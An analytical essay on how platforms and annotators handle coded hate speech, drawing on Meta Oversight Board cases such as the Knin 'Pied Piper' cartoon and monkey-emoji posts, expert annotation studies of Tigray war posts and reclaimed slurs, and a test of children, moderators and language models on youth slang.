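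Meta keeps separate lists of slurs, each for one "market", a combination of region and language. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, regional teams study how people use a word locally and must assess at least 50 posts containing it. Policy teams then check the evidence against Meta's definition of a slur. Reviewers also get guidance on permitted uses, such as condemning a slur or applying it to oneself. The 50-post minimum is a reasonable precaution against banning a word too hastily, but it probably also delays the listing of new codes.

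Meta audits the lists every year, with extra audits around elections and crises, as it explained in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024). Reviewers can propose changes between audits. Other rules have changed more often. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, a 2019 investigation based partly on leaked documents, describes updates arriving as slide decks of 10 to 20 pages. In 2018 Facebook classed the vomiting emoji as hate speech in some contexts, and by December it had added the emoji to its bullying rules too. Moderators' questions went into a spreadsheet for Facebook, which often didn't answer them.

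A word's meaning can change before a company updates its list of slurs. "Tugeges" spread during Kenya's 2022 elections as an insult to voters from the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group. Meta listed it as a slur in January 2024. By then, according to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, many Kenyans were using it for anyone who followed a politician blindly. In early 2025, Meta's software removed a comment that used the word to mock a politician's supporters, and a human reviewer upheld the removal. Both decisions were correct under the list. Meta removed the word from the list in July 2025, after the Board asked about it.

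In 2023 Meta considered the Polish word "murzyn", a term for Black people, and decided not to add it to its list. It argued that the word had historically been neutral and that its similarity to other words could lead to wrongful removals. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) recommended adding it, citing Polish dictionaries and the views of Black-led groups in Poland. A minority of the Board disagreed because they wanted clearer evidence that the word inherently excludes and intimidates people. In June 2025 Meta said it had begun reassessing the word.

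### The Knin cartoon

In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted a version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" edited so that the sign at the city gate read "Knin" instead of "Hamelin". In the story, rats take over the city until a piper from the village of Čavoglave lures them into a tractor, which vanishes. The narrator ends by saying that everyone lived happily ever after.

The video never mentions Serbs. To understand it, a viewer has to know that Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state in Croatia during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook the city in 1995 during Operation Storm, and Serbs fled, some of them on tractors. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer known for an anti-Serb song. To anyone who knows this history, the cartoon depicts Serbs as rats and celebrates their expulsion.

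People viewed the video more than 380,000 times and reported it 397 times. Reviewers made about 40 decisions to leave it up, most of them on appeal, according to the Oversight Board. The Board's summary refers to about 40 moderators, but Meta's figure was for decisions, so fewer people may have been involved. All the reviewers spoke Croatian, and none escalated the video to Meta's specialist teams, who can consider intent and have more leeway to consider context. After a certain number of decisions to leave the video up, software began to reject new reports automatically.

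Meta's policy team reviewed the video again in January 2022, when the Board selected the case for full review. It concluded that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not the letter, and removed it. Meta makes a "spirit of the policy" decision when the stated purpose of a rule clearly covers a case that its wording does not directly address. While drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta changed its position again, saying that the video had also broken the letter of the policy and that all the earlier reviews had been wrong. The Board agreed, but added that the policy should have stated clearly that implicit references counted.

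### Did the reviewers understand it?

The reviewers may have missed the cartoon's meaning, or they may have understood it but thought the rule required them to ignore anything the video left unstated. The difference matters for AI training because the two explanations call for different remedies. Reviewers who missed the meaning need help from people who know it. If they understood it but set that knowledge aside, the company already has the knowledge it needs but hasn't recorded it. A classifier trained on those 40 decisions would learn that the cartoon was acceptable.

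The evidence suggests that the reviewers understood the video. Comments on it and hundreds of reports show that ordinary viewers recognised the Serbs in it, and the Board describes their forced removal as widely known in Croatia. Meta instructed reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent. Its policy team also decided at first that the wording didn't cover the video, despite knowing by then what the cartoon meant. Reviewers working through a queue could easily have read the rule the same way.

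A Polish case supports this explanation more directly. In April 2023 a Facebook user posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning". The user's profile said "I am a transphobe". The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* records 12 reports, only two of which reached human reviewers. Both left the post up, as did another reviewer on appeal.

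Meta told the Board that these decisions matched "a strict application of our internal guidelines". Under those guidelines, an attack on a flag alone counted as an attack on a concept, which was allowed. Meta later reasoned that a concept cannot hang itself, so the post had to be about people. Experts told the Board that curtains did not seem to be a recurring code for transgender people, so a list of known codes would probably not have helped. A reader could work out the joke from the picture and text, but the guidelines gave reviewers a reason to consider only the flag.

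Meta's statement still doesn't establish what the Polish reviewers were thinking. They may have missed the joke and reached the decision that the guidelines happened to support. The Croatian evidence is uncertain for similar reasons. A reviewer who speaks Croatian can miss an allusion, especially when skipping through a video over two minutes long. Some reviewers might have understood the cartoon but regarded it as satire. The 40 decisions were also made under the same instructions, so they are weaker evidence than 40 independent judgements.

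The lack of escalation also doesn't show whether the reviewers understood the video. Meta encouraged reviewers to escalate when in doubt, but a reviewer who was sure the rule didn't cover implicit attacks would have had no reason to escalate, and neither would one who saw only a cartoon about rats. The Board wrote only that the pattern "suggests" reviewers were looking for an explicit comparison. A one-sentence note from each reviewer about what the video meant could have settled the question.

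In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, Meta agreed to clarify its approach to implicit hate speech. It would remove such posts only if someone escalated them and Meta could reasonably understand the user's intent. One of its examples was a picture of a neo-Nazi rally captioned "wow", which could express either admiration or horror. The example is fair, but the policy relies on escalation, and no reviewer escalated the Knin cartoon. A reviewer who recognises a coded attack has to escalate it, and an ordinary record of their decisions may never show that they understood it.

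### Monkey emoji in Brazil and Ireland

In *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), the Oversight Board describes two cases it decided on 10 February 2026. Both posts used monkey emoji to refer to Black people, a code Meta's guidelines already covered. The Brazilian post was a film clip of two men arguing over who owned a monkey. The user had labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and captioned the clip with a single monkey emoji.

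The other was a comment on an Instagram video in which someone in Ireland condemned a racist incident. The commenter looked forward to having "glorious fun" on the street with "all the" monkeys, using emoji instead of the word "monkeys".

Meta's classifiers flagged both posts as possible violations but took no action. The system classified the Brazilian post as acceptable and could not confidently identify the Irish post's language, which was English. Users reported both posts, but Meta did not prioritise the reports for human review. On appeal, human reviewers left both posts up. Meta reversed these decisions and removed the posts in July 2025, after the Board had selected the cases.

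Meta's written rules seemed to cover this kind of abuse. The public policy names comparing Black people to apes as an example of dehumanising speech, and the internal guidance lists the monkey and banana emoji as possible ways to make that comparison. Meta also instructs reviewers to consider the whole post, including its images, caption and related comments. Meta blamed the mistakes on ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance on visual signs, and problems with language and software. One software fault had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta said it had fixed the fault and coached the reviewers.

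As with "cosmopolitan", moderators who know that the monkey emoji can be hostile must still judge whether it is hostile in a particular post. The Board looked at 150 of the most popular public posts containing the emoji and found that most used it with videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks. In discussions of Black people, some users used it as an insult and others to draw attention to racism. Some users who appeared to be Black applied it to themselves. A rule to delete every post containing the emoji would therefore have removed both abusive posts and a great deal of harmless material.

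Meta said it audited all its review teams every week and held sessions every two weeks where reviewers could ask about the policies. It had also added large language models as a second check on some decisions, but they were not used in these cases. Meta focused its classifiers on explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. That is reasonable for an emoji with so many harmless uses, but it makes the system more likely to miss coded abuse.

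The Board called for regionally appropriate, up-to-date training data. It formally recommended that Meta audit the data behind its hateful conduct systems and regularly add examples of emoji in all languages, including new hateful uses. It also recommended better coordination against hate campaigns and active monitoring during major sporting events. In its reasoning, the Board wrote that Meta should always send posts to reviewers with the right language and regional expertise, but it left this out of the numbered recommendations, which are the part of a decision that Meta has to answer. Meta had already told the Board that, with the fault fixed, all reviews should go to suitable reviewers.

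Outsiders supplied some of the knowledge needed to build training data on coded abuse. In a comment published on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2025), the organisation CyberWell identified "juice" and "tiny hat" as antisemitic code words and listed emoji that people use in the same way, including a juice box. Annotators could use this information to find examples, but they would still need to separate the abuse from ordinary posts about juice or hats.

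In an answer added to *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025) in April 2026, Meta lists the training-data recommendation as "implementing in full". It says that the data already include hateful uses of emoji across languages and that it generally updates them daily. But the Board had asked for detailed results of a first audit, and Meta promised only to consider how to share relevant insights in a confidential update, so the public can't check which regions or codes the data cover.

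Daily updates may not correct the problem either. Meta's classifiers learn from thousands of human decisions, and if reviewers keep leaving coded abuse up, their latest decisions could repeat the same error. This is an inference, since Meta hasn't disclosed whether the decisions in these two cases entered its training data.

Meta also agreed to monitor sporting events, but said it already coordinated its policies against hate campaigns. In *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins*, published on the opening day of the 2026 World Cup, Board member Julie Owono (2026) welcomed the commitments on training data and monitoring, but argued that Meta's existing policies still left a gap for people whom a hate campaign targets without naming them.

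### Removing a reclaimed Arabic slur

Word lists can also lead reviewers to remove harmless speech. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of words that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. The caption, in Arabic and English, explained that the user had suffered such abuse and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Meta's policy allowed people to use slurs in an empowering way or quote them to condemn them.

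Five fluent Arabic speakers reviewed the post in turn. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the first left it up and the second removed it. The third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it after another report, and the fifth upheld the removal. A Meta employee then happened to notice the case and flagged it for specialist review, after which Meta restored the post. The Board noted that posts in English, or from accounts with many American followers, are more likely to get this kind of attention.

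Chance and colleagues found that insiders often disagree about reclaimed slurs, but this user had explained the post's purpose. The reviewers who removed it may have recognised a listed word and read no further, or they may have read the caption and misunderstood the exception. Meta could not say which, because it didn't require reviewers to record their reasons.

The guidance on exceptions was in English, although the posts were not. The Board recommended translating it into Modern Standard Arabic. Meta refused. It argued in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words* that its guidance changed quickly, that translations could lag behind or introduce unreliable interpretations, and that all its reviewers were fluent in English. A translation might have made the exceptions easier to apply, but the decision contains no evidence that language caused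 these mistakes.

The list was also too broad. Meta had designated "zamel" as a slur in both its general Arabic market and its Maghreb market, which covers part of North Africa. According to an Oversight Board document on the case, Meta removed the word from the general list on 23 February 2022 after an audit, but kept it on the Maghreb list. This made the list more precise, but a Moroccan user could still be reclaiming the word, and a reviewer would have to recognise that from the post.

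Reviewers can also lack context, because they cannot use their knowledge of a community if the software hides the part of a post where that knowledge matters. In 2022 Instagram could not delete a single picture from a multi-picture post, so one listed word led it to remove the whole set. In a later case, Meta removed a single picture and left the others up. According to the Oversight Board, a second reviewer upheld that decision, but Meta's policy experts reversed it when they could see all the pictures.

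### Why a platform might still want strict rules

Meta has a serious argument for limiting what reviewers may infer. In a case about news reporting on the Taliban, it told the Oversight Board that these limits reduce "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement" and let its policies work at scale. Gebrekidan described a split in Sama's Ethiopian team over the war in Tigray, so if each moderator had been free to decide what a post meant, its removal could have depended on who reviewed it.

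A written rule also makes some mistakes easier to correct. If 40 reviewers leave up a video because they all think the policy requires an explicit comparison, Meta can correct them by amending one sentence, which is easier than correcting 40 people who each followed a different instinct. Lists of slurs can lead to the right decision too. In *South Africa Slurs* (2022), the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post containing a racial slur on Meta's list because it considered the slur degrading and harmful in a country still dealing with apartheid's legacy.

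Another reason is fair notice, meaning that people should be able to find out what a platform forbids before it punishes them. The Oversight Board also applies a principle from human rights law that rules must not give enforcers unlimited discretion. "Spirit of the policy" decisions fit poorly with this principle. In *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023), the Board criticised Meta for using them as secret exemptions with no clear criteria. In a later case about child marriage, it accepted Meta's removal of a post but wrote that the company should rarely make such decisions.

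Fair notice is a weaker argument for written rules when users cannot read them. Keeping a list of banned terms secret may make evasion harder, but it also keeps users from knowing where the limits are. Meta publishes its Community Standards but not its slur lists, and the Oversight Board asked it to explain why they remain confidential. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, complains that Meta has refused for years to disclose the terms it bans outright.

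Even with strict rules, reviewers have to use judgement on unclear posts, and Meta's instructions for these differ from one policy to another. Meta leaves up possible implicit hate speech if it can't determine the intent, but leans towards removing a listed slur when the context is missing. For claims about immigrants, reviewers leave a post up if they can't tell whether it refers to more than half the group. Meta therefore allowed a German post about immigrant "gang rape specialists", but a majority of the Oversight Board disagreed. Two reviewers who were equally unsure what their posts meant could correctly make opposite decisions, so someone using those decisions as training data would need to know which rule applied.

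The best argument for applying the rules strictly is therefore that it limits the power of individual reviewers, and this does not require them to discard what they know. A reviewer could record that the rats represent Serbs and that the current rule does not cover implicit comparisons. The platform would still get a consistent decision, and its policy staff would learn that the rule had missed an attack. These notes would take time to write, so a company might ask for them only on a sample of posts or after repeated reports.

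### How representative the cases are

The Board hears only some of the appeals it receives. It gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to the Oversight Board's *New Cases to Assess Content Sharing Critical Views of Immigration in Europe*. It also takes cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake, to find out why it happened. The Board's cases therefore probably overrepresent difficult posts and conspicuous errors.

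The cases therefore cannot provide an error rate. Forty wrong decisions about one cartoon do not show how often Croatian reviewers miss or disregard coded abuse, because nobody has published the number of similar posts they handled correctly. The cases also do not show whether wrongful removals are more common than failures to remove abuse. They are better evidence of how an error can happen. Even one well-documented case shows that fluent reviewers can repeatedly leave up a post whose meaning was clear to its audience.

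The records also depend heavily on what Meta chooses to disclose. In the Polish case, Meta did not allow the Oversight Board to publish details of the company's guidance on visual symbols, so outsiders cannot check whether a strict reading required the reviewers to leave the post up. The decisions contain no testimony from the reviewers. The Board's conclusions are also open to dispute, as its split over "murzyn" shows.

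Meta's weekly audits could give a better estimate of how often reviewers make mistakes, but only if auditors judge a post's meaning separately from whether the reviewer followed the guidelines. Auditors who read the hate speech policy as the reviewers did would have marked all 40 decisions on the Knin cartoon as correct.

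## Annotation studies: what is lost when judgements become labels

In an annotation study, several people judge the same post before anyone tells them the right answer. Platforms' records rarely show these initial judgements. Researchers can also bring the annotators together and ask why they disagreed. A study of posts about the war in Tigray, the same war that divided Sama's Ethiopian team, did both.

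### Seven experts and 340 posts

Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities published the study in 2025 as *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*. According to DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*, they wanted to find out what moderators of such posts need besides language skills, and how best to resolve disagreements between experts about what is harmful.

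*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study in which seven people labelled 340 posts about the war in Tigray over four months. The annotators were activists, journalists and at least one former moderator, and were fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English. The researchers used keyword searches to collect 5.5 million posts about the war from Twitter, now X, and wrote a codebook based on X's rules about hateful conduct, violent speech, harassment and similar subjects. Each week, the annotators received a random batch of 55 posts. Because the researchers searched by keyword, they probably missed posts that referred to the war only in code.

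allAfrica's *Ethiopia*, a news report that quotes the paper at length, describes the annotators as free of time constraints. The researchers did keep the batches small, so that nobody would spend more than an hour on distressing material. Fifty-five posts in an hour is about 65 seconds each, not much more than the 50 seconds Sama allowed. The experts' main advantage was probably that they read 55 posts a week, instead of more than 500 a day, and then met to discuss the ones they had disagreed about.

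### Fluent readers who missed the code

One of the posts translates from Amharic as "Clean the cockroaches". To recognise it as genocidal, a reader had to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. An annotator who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout missed the reference. Another, who lived abroad and had studied and archived harmful posts during the war, recognised it quickly. The researchers concluded that people with the right language and cultural knowledge could still miss harmful posts if they hadn't spent enough time on the platforms where they circulated.

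This complicates the usual advice to hire people from the affected region. The annotator in Tigray had lived through the war, but the blackout had cut off access to the networks where people attacking Tigrayans spread the insult. When abusers develop a code among themselves, their targets may not learn it for some time. A platform that recruited only from the targeted group could miss codes that a researcher who reads the abusers' channels would catch.

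"Woyane" caused a different problem, because annotators attached different meanings to it. In Tigrinya it means "revolutionary". Eritreans use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a political party. During the war, the Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the TPLF. The annotators learned of these differences when they discussed why they had disagreed on how to label a post containing the word.

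The meaning can determine whether a post breaks the rules. Ali (2026), the study's lead author, points out in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* that a platform may give a political party less protection than an ethnic group. A post calling for the defeat of the Woyane, for example, could be ordinary wartime politics or a threat against a whole people, depending on the reading. If a guideline gave only one translation, moderators would decide some of these cases wrongly and have no reason to suspect it.

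To label other posts, annotators had to know about events. They classed a post with the hashtag "#FakeAxumMassacre" as denial of a violent event because survivors had described the massacre and Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press had corroborated it. Someone unfamiliar with the war could understand the words of the hashtag without knowing whether its author was correcting a rumour or denying an atrocity.

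Ali groups the useful skills into eight categories, including knowledge of particular dialects, deep understanding of a culture, familiarity with particular networks and platforms, and teamwork. Teamwork matters because no single annotator could judge every kind of post. According to Iyer, the journalists were better at spotting misinformation, and the activists were better at spotting slurs against specific communities. Seven people are too few to establish a general difference between professions, though the result is unsurprising.

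The researchers also interviewed 15 moderators who worked for a large platform through a contractor they call OutModeration. Iyer describes them as former moderators, while Ali describes them as current ones. The moderators reported that the contractor hired for language skills and tested cultural awareness with questions about public figures and political events, which candidates could easily look up online. Employers also assess whether candidates can cope with the psychological strain. None of these tests would have distinguished the annotator who recognised the cockroach insult from the one who missed it.

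### Counting votes and talking it through

At first, the seven experts disagreed about 71% of posts. After five meetings, they disagreed about 40%. They settled on a final label for each disputed post, so the 40% is probably how often their separate judgements of later batches differed before they discussed them. If so, the experts were applying what they had learned in one meeting to the next week's posts.

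Even 71% is less alarming than it sounds, because one dissenter among seven people makes a post disputed. If each person had an independent 10% chance of departing from the expected answer to a yes-or-no question, the seven would disagree about 52% of posts.

Disputes are less common in the records of working moderators. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities over five years and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. Many of the disputed cases involved trolling or brigading (organised flooding of a community), where the users' intent was hard to read. A log is unlikely to show a disagreement unless a second moderator looks at the case, so the true rate may be higher.

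The Tigray researchers also compared the labels the experts reached through discussion with those a majority vote would have produced. Iyer reports that 51% of the majority-vote labels differed from the discussed ones. This does not prove that the discussed labels were right, since the researchers had no third set of answers to check both against.

Discussion still has an advantage for coded harm, because one person's knowledge can be enough. Suppose one person in seven knows a particular code. A random panel of seven has about a 66% chance of including somebody who knows it, but only about a 1% chance of having a majority who do. The panel will therefore nearly always vote that the post is harmless, but if the members discuss it first, anyone who knows the code can explain it and the others can check the explanation. If researchers count votes, adding more annotators from the same population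 makes this worse, because a large panel will almost certainly outvote the people who know the code.

OutModeration nevertheless used majority voting. Its moderators complained that the larger ethnic or gender group always won, whether or not it was right. Representatives of the platform usually made the final decision. Moderators who objected to the wording of a policy could tell their superiors, but this rarely changed anything. A quality analyst told the researchers that moderators had to understand the policy and that "it's not about what you know".

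Accuracy scores made moderators less willing to object. The researchers recommended ending overly harsh penalties for moderators whose scores fall short twice in a row, because the penalties discourage knowledgeable people from disagreeing. Elswah's interviewees in Nairobi had similar worries about their scores.

The experts in the study also found fault with the codebook, which was based on X's policies, because it did not include new dehumanising words they had noticed. Unlike commercial moderators, they could raise this without risking their pay. X did not respond to an invitation to comment on the study, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*.

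### Learning from colleagues or giving way to them

In some cases, one annotator in the Tigray study persuaded all the others. That should happen when only one person knows a code, but it can also happen when one person is more confident or more senior. The agreement rate rises either way. People who meet regularly also learn each other's opinions and may start giving the answers they expect the group to choose. Some of the fall from 71% to 40% could be due to conformity, but the percentages alone cannot show how much.

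*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) examined pairs of people who discussed by chat whether a tweet was misleading and what note to write about it. It reports that judging posts together helps less when people openly signal their politics. The study covered misleading tweets rather than coded abuse, but annotators discussing a civil war would have at least as many occasions to reveal which side they favour.

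The choice of participants matters for a similar reason. The Tigray panel was small and included activists. Another seven people with equal knowledge but different sympathies might have agreed on different labels, so agreement within one panel is not evidence that every informed person would agree. The activists' judgements are still useful, since some of them knew the slurs best.

Researchers could partly distinguish learning from conformity by asking annotators to judge posts alone before a meeting and again a few weeks afterwards. An annotator who had learned what "cockroaches" meant should recognise the insult in a new post, while one who had merely given way might return to the old answer. It would also help to keep the first answers, because a dataset with only the final label doesn't show whether all seven annotators saw the abuse at once or six missed it until the seventh explained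 it.

### Insiders who know the word but disagree

The reclaimed slurs that Chance and colleagues studied are different, because the annotators already knew the words. The researchers collected about 12,000 tweets containing the three slurs, along with texts from existing hate speech datasets. They then selected texts that an automated tool had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so borderline scores do not explain the disagreement.

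Annotators considered whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context it appeared. They also decided whether they would want moderation software to report the text as hate speech, first supposing that the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to and then supposing that the writer did not. With a single label, each annotator would have had to guess whether the writer belonged to the group, and nobody using the dataset would have known which guess they had made.

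The researchers then compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, a Google service that rates text for toxicity and related qualities, including attacks on identity. For each text, they took the difference between the share of annotators who would report it and the service's identity-attack score, and averaged these differences. A smaller gap means that the software came closer to the annotators. The results from Chance and colleagues were as follows:

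| Slur | Agreement: is it derogatory? | Agreement: report if an insider wrote it? | Agreement: report if an outsider wrote it? | Software gap, insider writer | Software gap, outsider writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Annotators agreed most on whether the word was derogatory, but even there agreement was far below the 0.80 that researchers usually consider high. The negative figure for the n-word may partly reflect a widely shared wish to report outsiders who use it, because Krippendorff's alpha can fall to around zero when annotators give almost every text the same answer.

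The software gap for the n-word was three times as large when the supposed writer was Black, even though the texts and the software's scores were identical in both comparisons and only the supposed writer changed. The software never gave a text containing the n-word a score below 0.40. One of the texts it misjudged paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. If a platform relied on these scores, it would tend to treat Black users as though they were outsiders using the slur.

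With only six annotators for the n-word, one person's answer changed the share by 17 percentage points. An identity-attack score also isn't quite a measure of whether someone wants a text reported. These problems make the exact gaps uncertain, especially the smaller ones, but they would not easily explain a threefold difference.

Some disagreements had ordinary causes. One tweet mocked women for wanting "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense, so they gave it opposite labels. A few texts used the f-word in its British sense of "cigarette", and some used the b-word for an actual dog. One person did not feel comfortable judging texts that also contained slurs against other groups. Annotators left blank nearly 12% of the required answers for the b-word. Statistical software treats these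 blanks as missing data, although some annotators may have skipped questions because of a considered view about who should judge the text.

### Missing knowledge, unclear rules and different values

Annotators may disagree because some of them lack a fact, because the rule is unclear, or because they want different things from moderation. The labels can look identical in all these cases, but each needs a different remedy.

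Missing knowledge is the easiest cause to deal with, at least when someone on the panel knows the missing fact. Anyone who learns that officials called Tigrayans cockroaches can see why the post is abusive. But sometimes the missing fact is who wrote the post or what it was replying to, and even a better-informed annotator cannot recover that, because the researchers removed it before annotation began.

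People who understand a post in the same way can still disagree on how to label it if the rule is unclear. Iyer reports that the Tigray annotators struggled to agree on whether some posts were dehumanising. Even a panel that knew every meaning of "Woyane" would need a rule for posts where the word could refer to either the party or the people. The remedy is to rewrite the rule, as Meta agreed to do after the Knin cartoon.

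People who share both the facts and the rule are still likely to differ in their values. Chance and colleagues told annotators whom to imagine as the writer, which removed one of the biggest unknowns, but agreement on whether to report the text was still only 0.18 for insiders and 0.15 for outsiders across the three slurs. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history affected their judgements. One Black annotator might reasonably want the n-word left up whenever a friend uses it while another might not want to see it at all, and a platform cannot settle that disagreement by finding out what the word means.

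It is often hard to tell whether annotators' labels reflect their values or their knowledge. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a study by Patton and colleagues of tweets from vulnerable people in Chicago. Community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. The review attributes this to the community members' wish to protect their own communities. But they might also have recognised threats that the students missed, which would lead to more flags too.

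Researchers could separate the causes of disagreement by explaining what the post means and collecting new labels, then clarifying the rule and collecting them again. Any disagreement that remained after both steps would probably come from values. The separation would be imperfect, because people's values affect which explanations they accept, but it would be more informative than treating all disagreement as error, which Munir and colleagues identify as the usual practice.

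### Guidelines that impose one reading or invite many

Researchers have to decide before annotation begins whether they want annotators to disagree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two approaches to writing annotation guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines tell annotators to apply one belief that the researchers have written down, for example that any comparison of an ethnic group to vermin is hateful. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own view, as in "Do you find this post hateful?", so the resulting dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. The paper does not rank the two, but argues that researchers should choose one deliberately and document which they used.

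*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for building a moderation system. This makes sense because a platform has to apply the same policy to everyone. Such guidelines also make disagreement easier to interpret, since annotators' labels shouldn't depend on whether they like the rule they are all trying to apply.

For coded harm, however, prescriptive guidelines can only impose interpretations that their writers have thought of. The Tigray experts worked from a codebook and still disagreed about most posts at first. When they met a new dehumanising word that the codebook omitted, following it strictly would have required them to mark the post as acceptable. Meta's rules seem to have led reviewers to leave up the Knin cartoon in much the same way.

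Descriptive guidelines allow an annotator to report abuse that no rule mentions, but annotators who don't know a code judge only the literal sentence. If researchers asked a thousand members of the public whether a post about "cosmopolitan" bankers was hateful, the result would mainly measure how many of them knew the antisemitic meaning, so a low figure would not be evidence that the post was harmless. Preference data has the same problem, because a reward model learns from raters' choices whether or not the raters understood the prompt.

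Descriptive guidelines are better suited to reclaimed slurs, since almost everyone involved knows the word and the researcher wants to find out what they think of it. For dogwhistles and other hidden meanings, it would make more sense to divide the task. People who know the code could first explain what the post means and record any disagreements. Annotators could then apply a single written rule to that explanation. This would keep the consistency that platforms need without requiring whoever writes the rule to know every code in advance.

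### What datasets leave out

Most abuse datasets provide little of the information that such a division would need. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 papers that introduced datasets of online abuse between 2016 and 2024. Although platforms often define abuse partly by what the user intended, only 20 of the papers mentioned intent when describing their annotation. Fifteen gave annotators context such as the surrounding conversation or details about the user, and 14 asked them to identify the target. Only three papers did all of these things.

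The figures depend on what the papers reported, and some annotators may have received fuller instructions than those published. But a researcher who downloads one of these datasets usually has only the published description. Wang and colleagues add that researchers tend to treat labels as universal, although annotators judged the posts away from the platform where people wrote them.

Adding context makes annotation slower and may expose private information about users. It can also reduce agreement, because annotators interpret the extra information differently. Since researchers often treat high agreement as a sign of quality, they have an incentive to leave context out. But annotators who saw only "Clean the cockroaches", without knowing about the war, might all wrongly agree that it was about pest control.

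Annotators' reasons usually go unrecorded as well. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators do not normally note which guideline they relied on for each post. It identifies only one earlier project that required them to do so, a study of antisemitism, and proposes recording the guidelines used for every item. Without this record, a researcher who later finds a mistake in one rule cannot tell which labels to correct.

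Researchers can lose more when they combine several people's answers. The simplest method is to take the majority. More elaborate statistical methods estimate each annotator's reliability, often from how well that person's answers agree with everyone else's, and give less weight to those who seem unreliable. This works well when the odd answers come from carelessness. But the only annotator who knows a code will also disagree with the others repeatedly, so these methods may rate that person as unreliable. Munir and colleagues similarly criticise statistical models that treat cultural differences as random error.

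Payment rules can discourage annotators from giving unusual answers. According to the same review, workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk report that requesters may reject their work and withhold payment if they depart from instructions. An annotator who recognises a dogwhistle may therefore mark the post as harmless because that answer is most likely to be paid, and researchers would then find no record of dissent in the dataset.

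## Tests of people and models on coded language

Unlike interviews, tests can show how often a moderator or a model interprets an expression correctly. Researchers need gold labels to score the answers. Insiders are usually the best people to supply these labels for coded language, but researchers may also want to test those same insiders.

### Slang that children know and moderators miss

This problem affects the most direct comparison of moderators with insiders. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested people and models on 100 expressions that children use on gaming, social media and video platforms. The people were 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators with experience of youth platforms. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, in versions available by the first half of 2025. Both groups were scored on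 their understanding of each expression's basic meaning, how context changed it, and the risks it could carry.

One of the expressions was "let him cook". When players admire a skilled builder on a livestream, it means that people should leave the builder alone because things are going well. In another of the paper's examples, a player ridicules a rival who wants a one-on-one match. A friend replies "let him cook" with a laugh, and skull emojis follow. Here the phrase means that the rival should go ahead and lose in front of everyone. A moderator who had read a definition would probably know only the friendly meaning. To recognise the mockery, they would have to know that players also use the phrase sarcastically, and connect it with the laughter and the skulls.

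The scores that Mehta and Giunchiglia report, in percent, were as follows:

| Group or model | Risk | Context | Basic meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 92.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Moderators | 38.0 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Parents | 35.0 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude | 42.3 | 56.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | 38.4 | 52.3 | 64.2 |
| Gemini | 36.2 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 | 32.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 |

Moderators scored three percentage points higher than parents at identifying risks. With 12 moderators and 18 parents, that gap is too small to show that professional experience helped. Moderators usually knew roughly what an expression meant, but they missed most of the ways someone could use it to hurt a child. The models had a similar weakness. GPT-4 detected 72.4% of direct risks, such as open bullying, but only 45.6% of those hidden in slang or jokes.

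These results suggest that an AI developer may not gain knowledge of coded abuse just by hiring moderators. The moderators in this study worked on youth platforms, but they had not learned on the job what the children learned by talking to each other. A moderator who knows a community's language only from reported posts may have little to teach a model about that community.

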